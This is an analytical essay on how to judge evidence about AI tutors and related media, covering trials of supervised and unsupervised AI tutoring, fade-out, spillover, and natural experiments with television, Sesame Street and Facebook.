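The last row is the best evidence of learning, because pupils had to answer a new question without help. The supervised AI was 5.5 percentage points ahead of the human tutors. Under the researchers' statistical model, there is a 95% chance that the true difference lies between −1.4 and +12.4 points (the 95% credible interval) and a 93.6% chance that the AI was better. The paper calls this a "clear advantage," which is too strong when the interval includes zero, but the result makes it unlikely that the supervised AI was much worse.

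The human baseline was also weaker than the first row suggests. Human tutors beat hints by 26 points when pupils retried the same question, but by only 4.6 points on the next topic (−0.7 to +9.7), so an AI could match them there without helping much more than hints do. The supervised AI beat hints by 10.1 points (4.6 to 15.4), so it probably did help more than hints.

These figures may make hints look worse than they are. The researchers counted a chat as a hint if the pupil canceled it before it began, and pupils who cancel may be less motivated. An intention-to-treat analysis would have kept those pupils in the tutoring group.

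The next-topic result also includes only pupils who reached the next topic on the same day, which covers 75% of the human sessions and 70% of the AI sessions. This difference could be due to chance, but if AI sessions took longer and weaker pupils ran out of time, the AI would look better than it was.

### What the trial couldn't test

The trial can't show how LearnLM would have done alone, because tutors changed about a quarter of its messages, though many of these edits were tiny, such as deleting an emoji. The tutors found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Their most common reason for stepping in was pacing, since LearnLM often kept asking questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Without supervision, it might have lost pupils' attention even when its mathematics was correct.

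Pupils in this trial chatted with whichever human tutor was on call or with LearnLM, which had no record of earlier conversations, so they didn't form a lasting relationship with either. Loeb and Robinson conclude in *Tutoring* that working with the same tutor over a long period helps motivate students. A human tutor who knows a pupil well might therefore be a much stronger baseline over a year than the tutors in this trial.

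The trial also can't isolate cumulative influence, because the same pupils had both kinds of session. Suppose each AI session makes a pupil more dependent on help and lowers his chance of solving any later problem by half a percentage point. After 20 AI sessions, his chance is 10 points lower. But the site chooses the tutor at random each time, so on average he has had as many AI sessions before a human session as before another AI session. The accumulated loss lowers his results equally after both, so comparing them shows only the half point from the latest session. The comparison would miss an accumulated benefit for the same reason.

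The AI's influence could also reach pupils through the human tutors. Some tutors said they had picked up new ways of questioning pupils from LearnLM. If they used these in their own sessions, the AI improved the human baseline and the measured difference shrank. The LearnLM Team and Eedi acknowledge both problems and recommend giving each pupil one kind of support for several months, then using outside tests.

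An older study ran longer, for nine weeks, but had a similar limitation because no student had only one kind of tutor throughout. Olney and colleagues had 34 American tenth graders alternate each week between a human tutor and Guru, a biology program that predates today's chatbots. Compared with class teaching alone, Guru raised scores by 0.71 SD immediately after a session and the human tutors by 0.66 SD. One to two weeks later, the advantages were 0.36 and 0.39 SD. Guru was about as effective as the human tutors on both tests, but about half of the benefit had gone by the second.

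### An hour with an unsupervised AI

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors without a human supervisor. Its 2,383 participants, mostly college students, took two tests with questions like those in the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Between the tests, they each spent an hour either with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching videos unrelated to the exam.

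People with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, and by 0.58 points less than people with a human tutor (90% confidence interval −2.18 to +1.03). The researchers counted the two kinds of tutor as equivalent if the whole interval fell within 4.09 points of zero. That margin is generous, because people with a human tutor improved by only about 6.7 points more than those who watched the videos, so an AI tutor with less than half of that benefit could have counted as equivalent. But even at the bottom of the actual interval, the AI tutors would provide about two-thirds of the benefit of human tutoring.

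The result for human tutors is less certain than the number of participants suggests, because students who share a tutor don't provide fully independent evidence about tutors in general. After allowing for this, the calculation had only 1.59 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information the margin of error is based on. Different human tutors might have changed the result. The researchers established equivalence for the mathematics questions but not for the verbal ones, where students with human tutors scored higher on average.

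This trial is better evidence about unsupervised AI than the one in British schools, but it is even weaker evidence about cumulative influence. An hour is too short for a student to come to rely on an AI tutor or get bored with one.

### A well-taught class as the baseline

One of the best-known results in favor of AI tutoring comes from a comparison with a class, not with human tutors. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), each student in a Harvard physics course took one lesson in class and another with an AI tutor that the researchers had built for the course, in random order. According to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), students learned roughly twice as much with the AI, as measured by a test taken immediately afterward.

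The class was a demanding baseline. Miller said it was already "very, very well taught" (Harvard University, 2024). The instructors used active learning, in which students spend much of the lesson working on problems and discussing them. In the University of Virginia's *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning in Introductory Physics*, a teaching specialist was glad that the researchers hadn't chosen traditional lectures, which would have been easier to beat.

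Still, students in even an excellent class have to share its instructors, and a human tutor might have outperformed the class too. Anania and Burke's tutored students did far better than students taught in whole classes. The Harvard result shows that an AI tutor can teach an introductory lesson better than a strong class does, but it doesn't show that AI can replace a human tutor. Kestin and colleagues suggest using AI to introduce material before class, leaving more class time for harder problems.

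### When there is no human tutor

A human tutor is the fair comparison for a student whose tutor an AI would replace, but many students have no tutor. Oreopoulos and Low report that intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student per year. In a national survey from December 2022 that Kraft and colleagues cite, 37% of American public schools said they offered it. Only a fifth of those schools strongly agreed that they could provide it effectively to every student who needed it.

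Suppose a school has 100 struggling students and can afford human tutors for ten of them. A human tutor raises a student's score by 0.3 SD and an AI tutor raises it by 0.2 SD. If the school replaces the human tutors and gives everyone the AI, ten students end up 0.1 SD worse off than they would have been and 90 end up 0.2 SD better off, for an average gain of (90 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.17 SD. The AI should be compared with a human tutor for the ten students who would otherwise have had one, and with no tutor for the other 90.

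The supervised AI from the British trial wouldn't help a school with no tutors, because it needs one to check its messages, but it might let each tutor help more pupils. When asked about LearnLM's most useful feature, 82% of the tutors chose support for working with several pupils at once. However, the trial didn't properly measure how many more pupils they could handle.

Schools can also combine AI and human tutors. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial in which students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic when their human tutors received live suggestions from an AI than when the tutors worked alone. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, a trial of simulated surgery, 22 of the 23 medical students taught by an AI said they would prefer to have an expert too.

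If an authority owes its students a tutor, as the village authority owed the children a teacher, a lack of tutors doesn't justify a weaker baseline. But an authority that tutors thousands of students probably can't match the results of small trials. Based on Kraft and colleagues' figures, human tutoring at that scale would probably improve learning by about 0.16 standard deviations, which is the effect the AI would have to beat.

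## What would students have learned without the AI?

A school without an AI tutor still has teachers, textbooks and often other software. Trials of AI in education therefore compare AI with very different alternatives, and their results range from gains of about 0.3 standard deviations to a loss of almost 0.4. To interpret a result, we need to know what the control group had and whether students took the final test without help.

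### An AI tutor inside a package

Oreopoulos and Low ran a trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years, from 2024 to 2026. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, a website of mathematics videos and exercises, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Students who had fallen behind used both in daily sessions. Khanmigo asks questions and gives hints but doesn't give the answers.

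The program raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 SD a year over the whole trial and by 0.08 SD in the second year, when students practiced more. The control grades kept their usual sessions, in which teachers taught small groups and handed out worksheets. In 14 of the 18 schools, control students also used mathematics software without a conversational AI. About a quarter of the control students in the second year had been in the program the year before, because the researchers assigned the program by grade and students moved up a grade. So the control group doesn't show how students would have done if they had never had the AI, or if they had received no help.

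The program's effect is also different from Khanmigo's effect, because the students got a new website and a new tutor at the same time. The total has two parts:

program's effect = (Khan Academy with Khanmigo − Khan Academy alone) + (Khan Academy alone − usual sessions).

The trial estimates only the sum, and Khanmigo's effect is the part in the first pair of brackets. To gauge its size, Oreopoulos and Low used earlier research on Khan Academy without AI, in which each hour of practice over a year was associated with a gain of 0.0047 SD on the same test, or 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used the time best. Students in the program averaged 10.8 hours in the second year. At those rates, Khan Academy alone would have added between 0.05 and 0.09 SD. The program added 0.084 SD, so Khanmigo's contribution would be between −0.01 and +0.03 SD.

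This calculation is rough because the earlier research didn't randomize practice and the 95% confidence interval for the second-year gain runs from about 0 to 0.16 SD. Khanmigo may have had an effect, but the test scores can be explained without one.

Usage records support the same conclusion. In the second year, 96% of the students whose records the researchers could match sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khanmigo is unlikely to have changed much for students who rarely used it.

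The program's total effect is the right figure for a school district deciding whether to pay about $15 per student per year, but a parent who wants to know what talking to an AI did for her son would need a different one.

### The same software with the AI switched off

To isolate the AI's effect, researchers can give the control group everything except the AI. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) did this in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, working in the same school district with NUMI, a mathematics website built for the experiment. More than 6,000 middle-school students used it for one class period. The website randomly assigned some of them an AI tutor and gave everyone the same videos and exercises. Students without the tutor saw a worked solution when they made a mistake, while the tutor also offered hints and walked students through the problem.

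The researchers also randomized whether students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, and which of two topics they practiced. A week later, everyone took a four-question test covering both topics. Testing the unpracticed topic provides a check, because if the students with the AI simply happened to be better at mathematics, they should do better on that topic too.

Among students who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, 40.2% of those with the AI correctly answered the question on the first exercise they had practiced, compared with 37.0% of those without it. This difference is encouraging but uncertain (p = 0.065). It is also fairly large next to the 4.3 points by which practicing without the AI or the three-in-a-row rule had raised the success rate on such questions. The AI made almost no difference on the matching question from the unpracticed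 topic, and it had no clear effect on students who could move on whenever they liked.

After a mistake, students with the AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right, but they also took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. Because the class period had a fixed length, this left less time for later exercises. An AI tutor can therefore take time away from practice even when the student spends the whole lesson on mathematics.

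The NUMI trial gives a cleaner estimate of what an AI adds than the Tennessee trial does, but it covers only a single lesson, so it is weak evidence about cumulative influence.

### How 0.26 SD became more than a year of learning

A trial in Sierra Leone produced a much larger gain. In Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), researchers enrolled 1,763 students in 48 classrooms and randomly chose half the classrooms to use Gemini, Google's AI, in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The other classrooms continued with ordinary lessons. On a test written by an outside company, the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 SD higher (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488).

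All the teachers had the same training, so training alone can't explain the gap. But the Gemini classrooms also got tablets or computers and followed a new routine, in which pairs of students worked with Gemini between an introduction and a class discussion led by the teacher. As in Tennessee, the trial measures a combined effect, here of Gemini, the devices and the routine. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the teachers' part as essential.

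Google and Fab AI equate the gain to "roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning progress." The conversion works like this:

years of learning = gain from the program / gain in an ordinary year.

The researchers took an ordinary year of learning to be worth between 0.15 and 0.21 SD, based on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, as dividing 0.258 by 1.7 and by 1.2 shows. If students normally gained 0.40 SD a year, the same result would be worth about eight months. If they normally gained 0.05 SD, it would be worth about five years. The students would know the same mathematics in each case, but any program looks more impressive when measured in years if the school usually teaches less.

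Other organizations convert effect sizes to learning time differently. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a non-randomized study in Arizona in which students who used an AI mathematics website more scored 0.11 SD higher. Accelerate, the research organization that commissioned the study, equated the difference to three months of learning. AEI's *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier* reports that an AI that chose problems of suitable difficulty raised exam scores by 0.15 SD, equivalent to six to nine months of schooling by some estimates. The table applies each conversion to the result from Sierra Leone.

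| Conversion | What 0.258 SD becomes |
|---|---|
| 0.11 SD is three months | 7 months |
| 0.15 SD is six to nine months | 10 to 15 months |
| 0.15 to 0.21 SD is a year | 1.2 to 1.7 years |

Each conversion may suit the students it was meant for, but a reader who compares headlines would think the programs differ more than they do.

The Sierra Leone figure also implies that eight weeks of ordinary progress, in a 40-week school year, would raise the control group's scores by only 0.03 or 0.04 SD. The Gemini classrooms would then have learned at least seven times as much as usual, even though they used Gemini in about half of their lessons. That is possible, but the benchmark may not fit these students or this test, which was written to match their curriculum. The estimate is also imprecise. Its confidence interval, converted in the same way, runs from about an eighth of a year to more than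 three years.

The program would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. That is an average, and stronger students gained more. The estimated benefit increased by 0.195 SD for each SD in a student's starting level, so a student who started 1 SD below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD.

### A tutor that few students used

An AI tutor seemed to do harm at the University of Maryland. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors there in the fall of 2025 for *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. According to Barshay, the researchers randomly chose 15 of the instructors to add a chatbot to their course websites. The chatbot, based on GPT-4o, drew on the instructor's materials.

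Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in those with the tutor. Across all courses, they were 0.29 SD lower, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Students with access to the tutor also participated 0.90 SD less on the course website.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, reports that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those had just one session. At the end of the term, only two instructors had it set to guide students toward answers instead of supplying them. Bartanen concludes that one could reasonably dismiss the findings, since offering a tutor that most students never used should have had almost no effect.

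Arithmetic supports the objection. If the tutor affected only the 15% of students who used it, a loss of 0.29 SD across all students would mean an average loss of 0.29 / 0.15 = 1.9 SD among users. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 3rd percentile, often after a single session. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the tutor but didn't use it, so something other than talking to the tutor must have lowered those students' grades.

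The tutor may have changed the courses. Instructors who expected it to answer questions may have explained less in class or replied to fewer emails. The harm would then be real, but it would be better described as an effect of how instructors responded to the tutor.

The other possibility is chance. The researchers randomized 30 instructors, so the 2,379 students provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose that, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, average grades vary from one instructor to another with an SD of 0.4 on the students' scale. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 15 instructors is then

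0.4 × √(1/15 + 1/15) = 0.15 SD.

Even if the tutor had no effect, a gap of 0.29 SD or more in either direction would appear about one time in 20. If the researchers had randomized students individually, the standard error would have been only about 0.04 SD. Comparing sections of the same course removes differences between subjects, but not differences in how strictly instructors grade, and it uses only some of the 30 instructors. The drop in participation has a similar weakness, because participation is a count of quizzes, assignments and discussion posts, and instructors decide how many of those to set.

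Students in the control sections could also use ChatGPT and other public chatbots. The trial therefore measures the effect of adding a course tutor when students already have access to public chatbots, and it can't show whether chatbots in general make students learn less.

### When instructors designed the AI

A larger university trial found the opposite. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, such as practice tutors and simulated business meetings. The researchers randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or wait a term. Both groups could use ordinary chatbots, and the new tools had to offer more than those chatbots already did. On supervised exams without AI, students in classes with the tools scored 0.32 SD higher (0.06 to 0.59).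 When the researchers counted each class equally, the gain was 0.26 SD (0.02 to 0.51).

Their baseline accounts for strict graders. They used difference-in-differences, as did the study of Replika users on Reddit. They measured each class's change from earlier classes the same instructor taught in the same course. An instructor who always sets hard exams lowers scores in both the earlier and later classes, so the effect cancels out. Strict grading is more likely to distort Liu and colleagues' comparison of final grades between instructors.

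The trial has its own weaknesses. Li and colleagues sensibly excluded ten class-terms because students could have used AI in the exams, but they decided this after registering their plan. Their main analysis also left out two classes that hadn't properly introduced the tools, though including them gave similar results. And an instructor who has spent months designing a tool may teach the whole course with more care, in which case this trial, too, would combine the tool's effect with that of better teaching.

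Li and colleagues think their results were better than those of earlier studies because instructors designed the tools. That may be true, but nobody randomly assigned some classes a tool designed by their instructor and others one designed centrally. The instructors in Maryland also had some control, since they chose the course materials and could change how the tutor responded. The two trials differ in their exams, their baselines and how much help instructors got, any of which could explain part of the gap.

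### What students can do when the AI is gone

Suppose a student solves nine problems out of ten with an AI and five without it. Her homework score of nine reflects what she and the AI can do together. To find out whether a year with the AI has affected her development, we have to test her without it and compare her with similar students who spent the year without it and take the same test under the same conditions.

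Some people will object that the student will have an AI for the rest of her life, so what she can do with it matters more than what she can do alone. This is a fair point for many jobs, and an employer may care only about her results with the AI. But it changes the question from how she has developed to how useful the tool is. She may also need some skill of her own to notice when the AI has misunderstood the problem.

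An AI can appear to help or harm learning depending on whether students are tested with it or without it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly gave Turkish high-school students an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or no AI. According to Live in the Future, the ordinary version improved performance on practice problems by 48% and the hint version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the hint version scored about the same as those who had never had AI.

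Success during practice is a poor substitute for a later test, even when that success has nothing to do with AI. In the NUMI trial, requiring three correct answers in a row raised the share of students who managed it by 29 percentage points, but the requirement alone made no detectable difference to results on a test a week later.

Restricting when students can use an AI tutor doesn't always help them learn. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) compared university students who had a textbook and an AI tutor with students who had only the textbook. Access to the AI raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it throughout did better than those who first had to read by themselves.

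### Giving up after the AI disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments, including the one in which people did worse at reading problems just after losing access to an AI. The other two used fraction problems, and together they show how much a baseline can distort a result.

In the first experiment, people who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of the final three problems, and the control group solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who got fewer than three of the first 12 problems right, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. People with the AI could pass this check by copying its answers. The final analysis left out 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the control group had lost more of its weakest members.

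In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% for the AI group and 77% for the control group) but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping, 10% compared with 7%, was not statistically significant.

The paper also reports that people who used the AI mainly to get answers did worst afterward, solving 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. This fits the idea that copying answers hurts later performance, but people chose how to use the AI. The 37 people who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the 77% in the control group. Not using the AI can't have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though their scores on the easy problems weren't significantly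 different. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that using AI can improve how well students perform without it. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, and the rest could use only ordinary sources such as websites and a library. On an unaided test immediately afterward, the students who could use AI for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher.

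The two papers may disagree because their participants had different reasons to make an effort. Contractor and Reyes told students that they would be tested and that their payment depended on how well they did. The people doing fractions earned the same amount whatever they answered, and they lost access to the AI without warning. Most of them (61%) said they had used it mainly to get answers. In the essay experiment, Contractor and Reyes classified only 9% of the AI users as mostly having the AI do the work.

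Contractor and Reyes also gave both groups the same amount of time. A student at home might use an AI to finish the essay in ten minutes and then stop studying. The experiment shows how AI affects what students learn in an hour of study, but AI's effect over a year also depends on how many hours they still study.

### Does the difference last?

Education researchers call it fade-out when the gap between students who had a program and students who didn't shrinks after the program ends. It is common and can happen in two ways. Suppose students with an AI tutor finish the year at 66 and the control group at 60. A year later, the tutored students may have forgotten what they learned and dropped to 61, while the control group has stayed at 60. Or the tutored students may have risen to 71 while the control group, whose teachers have now covered the same material, has risen to 70. The gap has shrunk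 from 6 points to 1 in both cases. In the second case, nobody has lost anything, and the tutor's main effect was to teach the material a year early.

Harm can fade in the same way. A student who relied on an AI in the fall might catch up by spring if she then has to work without it. The harm can also grow if she needs the fall's material to understand the spring's.

Delaying a test may even reverse which of two teaching methods appears better. In an experiment by Roediger and Karpicke (2006), students who reread a passage remembered more of it after five minutes than students who had practiced recalling it, but less after a week. An AI that makes explanations easy to follow could have the same effects as rereading, so a test at the end of the lesson may overestimate how much it helps students learn.

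How much an effect fades also depends on the unit. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, the AI group's advantage fell by almost half after a week, from 7.2 percentage points to 3.9. Measured in standard deviations (SDs), it fell by only a quarter, from 0.28 to 0.21. The drops differ because scores were less spread out on the second test. Dividing the points by the SDs gives an SD of about 26 points on the first test and 19 on the second. The later figure is also uncertain in either unit, because a simple comparison of 211 people has a standard error of about 0.14 SD.

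The table shows what each trial compared and whether it included a later test.

| Trial | What the comparison group had | Final measure | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oreopoulos and Low | Usual sessions, often with other software | School district's test | The next school year |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | The same software without AI | Four questions | One week |
| Google and Fab AI | Ordinary lessons | Outside company's test | None reported |
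| Liu and colleagues | Courses without the tutor | Final grades | None reported |
| Li and colleagues | Courses without the new tools | Supervised exams without AI | None reported |
| Contractor and Reyes | Ordinary sources | Test without AI | One week |
| *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* | The same problems without AI | Problems without AI | None |

Only Oreopoulos and Low looked for effects a year later, and their data can't show whether any effect lasted. Students who had Khanmigo only in the first year were 0.058 SD ahead at the end of the second, with a standard error of 0.064, so the true difference could be anything from a small loss to a gain of almost 0.2 SD. The first year's effect was only about 0.02 SD, which left very little gain that could fade.

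The experiments on persistence leave a bigger gap, because their participants used the AI for only a few minutes and took the final test immediately afterward. A drop of 6 percentage points could vanish by the next morning, or it could grow with daily use over a year. To find out, researchers would have to randomize access to AI for months and test students without it several times during that period and again long afterward.

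## How can effects be measured once almost everyone is exposed?

To test what months of AI use do to people, researchers need a group that goes without it. Where almost everybody uses AI, the few who don't may have strict parents, a religious objection or no reliable internet, and any of these could affect how they develop. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who goes without AI, but those people still live among people who use it. A student in the no-AI group has a teacher who plans lessons with a chatbot, classmates who use one for homework and perhaps, as Tappin noted, a friend who is too busy with a chatbot to talk.

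Statisticians call it spillover, or interference, when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. The formula Y(1) − Y(0) assumes no interference, because it allows each person only two potential outcomes, regardless of what anyone else uses. A class of 30 students has 2³⁰ possible patterns of AI use, or about a billion, and if other students' use matters, a student could have a different outcome under each.

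### One person quitting and everyone quitting

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, focuses on two kinds of intervention. A local intervention changes only one person's social media use, while a global intervention changes everyone's. Felton gives the analogy of a badly ventilated apartment building full of heavy smokers, where a tenant who quits alone still breathes her neighbors' smoke and so gains less than she would if they all quit.

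The two effects can even have opposite signs, as in these invented loneliness scores for a teenager with or without an AI companion.

| | Her friends don't use companions | Her friends use companions |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't use one | 30 | 45 |
| She uses one | 34 | 40 |

If her friends already use companions, a trial would find that having one makes her 5 points less lonely. But she is 10 points lonelier than she would be if nobody used them:

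40 − 30 = (40 − 45) + (45 − 30), or 10 = −5 + 15.

The trial estimates only the −5. It misses the 15 points of spillover because her friends use companions whichever group she is in.

Felton describes four ways in which social media might affect someone who has quit, and each could apply to AI. Friends may show her what they have seen, as they might pass on a chatbot's advice. Their moods may affect hers. They may socialize without her, or see each other less in person. And institutions may adapt, as a school would if it set harder homework assuming everyone has AI help. Spillovers can also be good. A student who learns algebra from an AI may explain it to a friend in the control group, which would make the AI look less useful than it is.

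Felton therefore concludes that small effects in trials where individuals quit social media are little evidence against the theory that its mass adoption harmed teenagers. That is right, but it isn't evidence for the theory either. To get such evidence, researchers need to compare whole communities, and research on older media shows how to do this without running a trial.

### When television reached some cities first

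Most American cities got television between the early 1940s and the mid-1950s. The timing was partly accidental, because the government stopped issuing station licenses from 1948 to 1952 while it dealt with signal interference. In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) used this delay to study over 300,000 students in grades 6, 9 and 12 in 1965.

In a city where broadcasts began in 1954, the sixth graders had grown up with television, but the twelfth graders were already six when it arrived. In a city that had television by 1948, both grades had grown up with it. The basic calculation is

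effect of later arrival = (grade 12 − grade 6 in late cities) − (grade 12 − grade 6 in early cities).

This is difference-in-differences again, with age groups instead of before and after, so it assumes that only television changed the gap between older and younger students. The early markets had five times the population of the late ones and 24% higher incomes, so Gentzkow and Shapiro adjusted for both. After that, students' family backgrounds didn't significantly predict their exposure to television, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

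Each extra year of television before school raised average adolescent test scores by an estimated 0.02 SD. The result was not statistically significant, but it makes a loss of more than about 0.03 SD a year unlikely. The researchers counted exposure from age two to age six, so a total loss of up to 0.15 SD is still possible if every year mattered equally.

The effect of television seemed to depend on what it displaced. Television may have been more educational than having nothing to do, but less educational than being read to by a parent. Gentzkow and Shapiro used children's backgrounds to predict how often their parents had read to them. For children near the bottom of this scale, a year of television raised scores by an estimated 0.09 SD (p = 0.061). For those near the top, the estimate was negative but not significant.

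Comparing students within the same city also misses any effect that they all share. If television had led a city's schools to teach every grade differently by 1965, the effect would be the same for all its students and would cancel out. The design does allow for some spillovers between children of the same age.

### Who could receive Sesame Street?

When Sesame Street began in 1969, only about two-thirds of Americans lived where they could receive it. In many places it aired on a UHF channel, which had a shorter range than VHF and which many television sets couldn't pick up. Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, compared children who were below school age in 1969 with children who had already started school, in counties with better and worse reception. They assumed that, without the show, the gap between younger and older children would have changed in the same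 way in both kinds of county.

The researchers estimated that raising coverage by 30 percentage points, roughly the difference between weak and strong reception, made children 3.2 percentage points more likely to be in the right school grade for their age. About 20% of children were behind, so this reduced the share who were behind by roughly 16%. The researchers found no clear effect on how far people got in school. Employment in adulthood was about 1 percentage point higher, though they don't consider this strong evidence of a lasting benefit.

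The estimate measures the effect of access to the show, since nobody recorded which children watched. It implies that Sesame Street kept about one in ten of the children who gained access (3.2 of every 30) from falling behind, which is surprisingly large when only one in five was behind at all. Part of the benefit may have been spillover, because a teacher with better-prepared pupils has more time for the rest. The estimate may also be too high, perhaps because something else improved in the counties with good reception. Kearney and Levine adjusted for two likely candidates, the spread of food stamps and spending on the preschool program Head Start. Their records didn't show where people had lived in 1969, so they used the county where people lived at the time of each census. Errors from this substitution would usually make the effect look smaller.

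An early randomized trial of Sesame Street ran into the problem that AI researchers now face. The Educational Testing Service encouraged randomly chosen families to watch, but so many of the other families watched too that the comparison failed. The next year, it worked in places where poor families couldn't receive the show and gave some of them cable television or a UHF converter. Vocabulary scores improved by 0.36 standard deviations relative to the control group. Kearney praises this second design in AEA's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019).

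### Facebook opened one college at a time

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to other colleges in stages before admitting the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined Facebook's launch dates at 775 colleges with a national survey of students' health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just gained Facebook with the change at colleges that hadn't, assuming the two changes would otherwise have been equal.

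Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 SD (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15). The researchers equate this to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%. The survey didn't record who had an account, so the figure combines the effect on users with any spillover to the roughly 15% of students who stayed off the site. This combined effect is much closer to a global effect than anything a trial of individuals can measure.

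However, the result gives little sign that spillovers were large. Braghieri and colleagues note that the effect on severe depression, 0.07 SD, was close to the 0.09 SD effect on feeling depressed in the 2018 experiment that paid individuals to leave Facebook. If spillovers had caused most of the harm, we might expect the college estimate to be much larger. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the two studies differ in their participants, their dates and what Facebook was like at the time.

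Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, doubts that the colleges were similar enough to compare. Facebook opened first at elite universities and later at community colleges, and students at the elite universities already had worse mental health, by about as much as the estimated effect. Suppose that 20% of students at elite universities and 10% at community colleges are depressed, and that both rates then rise by a fifth, to 24% and 12%, for reasons unrelated to Facebook. The gap between them grows by 2 percentage points, which a difference-in-differences estimate would wrongly count as an effect of Facebook.

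The estimate also loses statistical significance if either the first or the last group of colleges is left out. Without the first group, it falls to 0.059 SD. Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could understate the average effect, because its students were more vulnerable and had Facebook the longest. Eckles accepts this but is more concerned about whether the comparison is valid for any group.

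As another check, Braghieri and colleagues compared students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time. This avoids comparing Harvard with community colleges, but, like the television study, it cancels out anything that affected the whole campus at once.

The harm appeared to grow with time, but the most reliable estimates stop two semesters after launch. By then, every college in the study had Facebook, so none remained to show what would have happened without it.

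### Small averages and large differences

Most research on screens can't use a staggered launch, so it compares heavier users with lighter ones. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about −0.06.

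The psychologist Jonathan Haidt disagrees that the association is small, at least for girls. In *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, he says that girls who use social media for more than four hours a day have two to three times the depression rate of girls who use it for an hour or less.

Figures like these can both be correct. If 100 of 1,000 girls are heavy users, and 24% of them are depressed compared with 12% of the others, heavy users have twice the risk, yet heavy use accounts for only about 1% of the variation in depression. Only 24 of the 132 depressed girls are heavy users, and 76 of the 100 heavy users aren't depressed. If heavy use caused the whole difference in risk, it would account for 12 of the 132 cases.

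After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* describes the disagreement between Haidt, who thinks that heavy use puts teenagers at risk, and Candice Odgers, who thinks that earlier poor mental health predicts later use. Results also depend on which statistical adjustments researchers make. In data from 1965, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that watching more television went with higher test scores if they adjusted for family background but not wealth, and with lower scores if they adjusted for wealth but not background.

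*How Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski May Have Obscured the Impact* argues that some well-known papers hide harm by averaging across different groups and technologies. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) reply that the critique lacks scientific rigor. A chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) combines surveys with experiments and natural experiments to argue that social media harms young people across whole populations.

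Even a perfect comparison of heavy and light users would miss a harm that affects both groups equally. If AI made everyone in a school 10 points lonelier, however much they used it, the comparison would show no effect.

Patti Valkenburg, Ine Beyens and colleagues have instead analyzed each teenager separately. For *The Effect of Social Media on Well-Being Differs from Adolescent to Adolescent* (2020), they surveyed 63 teenagers six times a day for a week. After passively browsing social media, 46% tended to feel better, 10% felt worse and 44% felt much the same. A larger study from 2021 followed 387 teenagers for three weeks. The association between social media use and self-esteem was close to zero for 88% of them, negative for 8% and positive for 4%.

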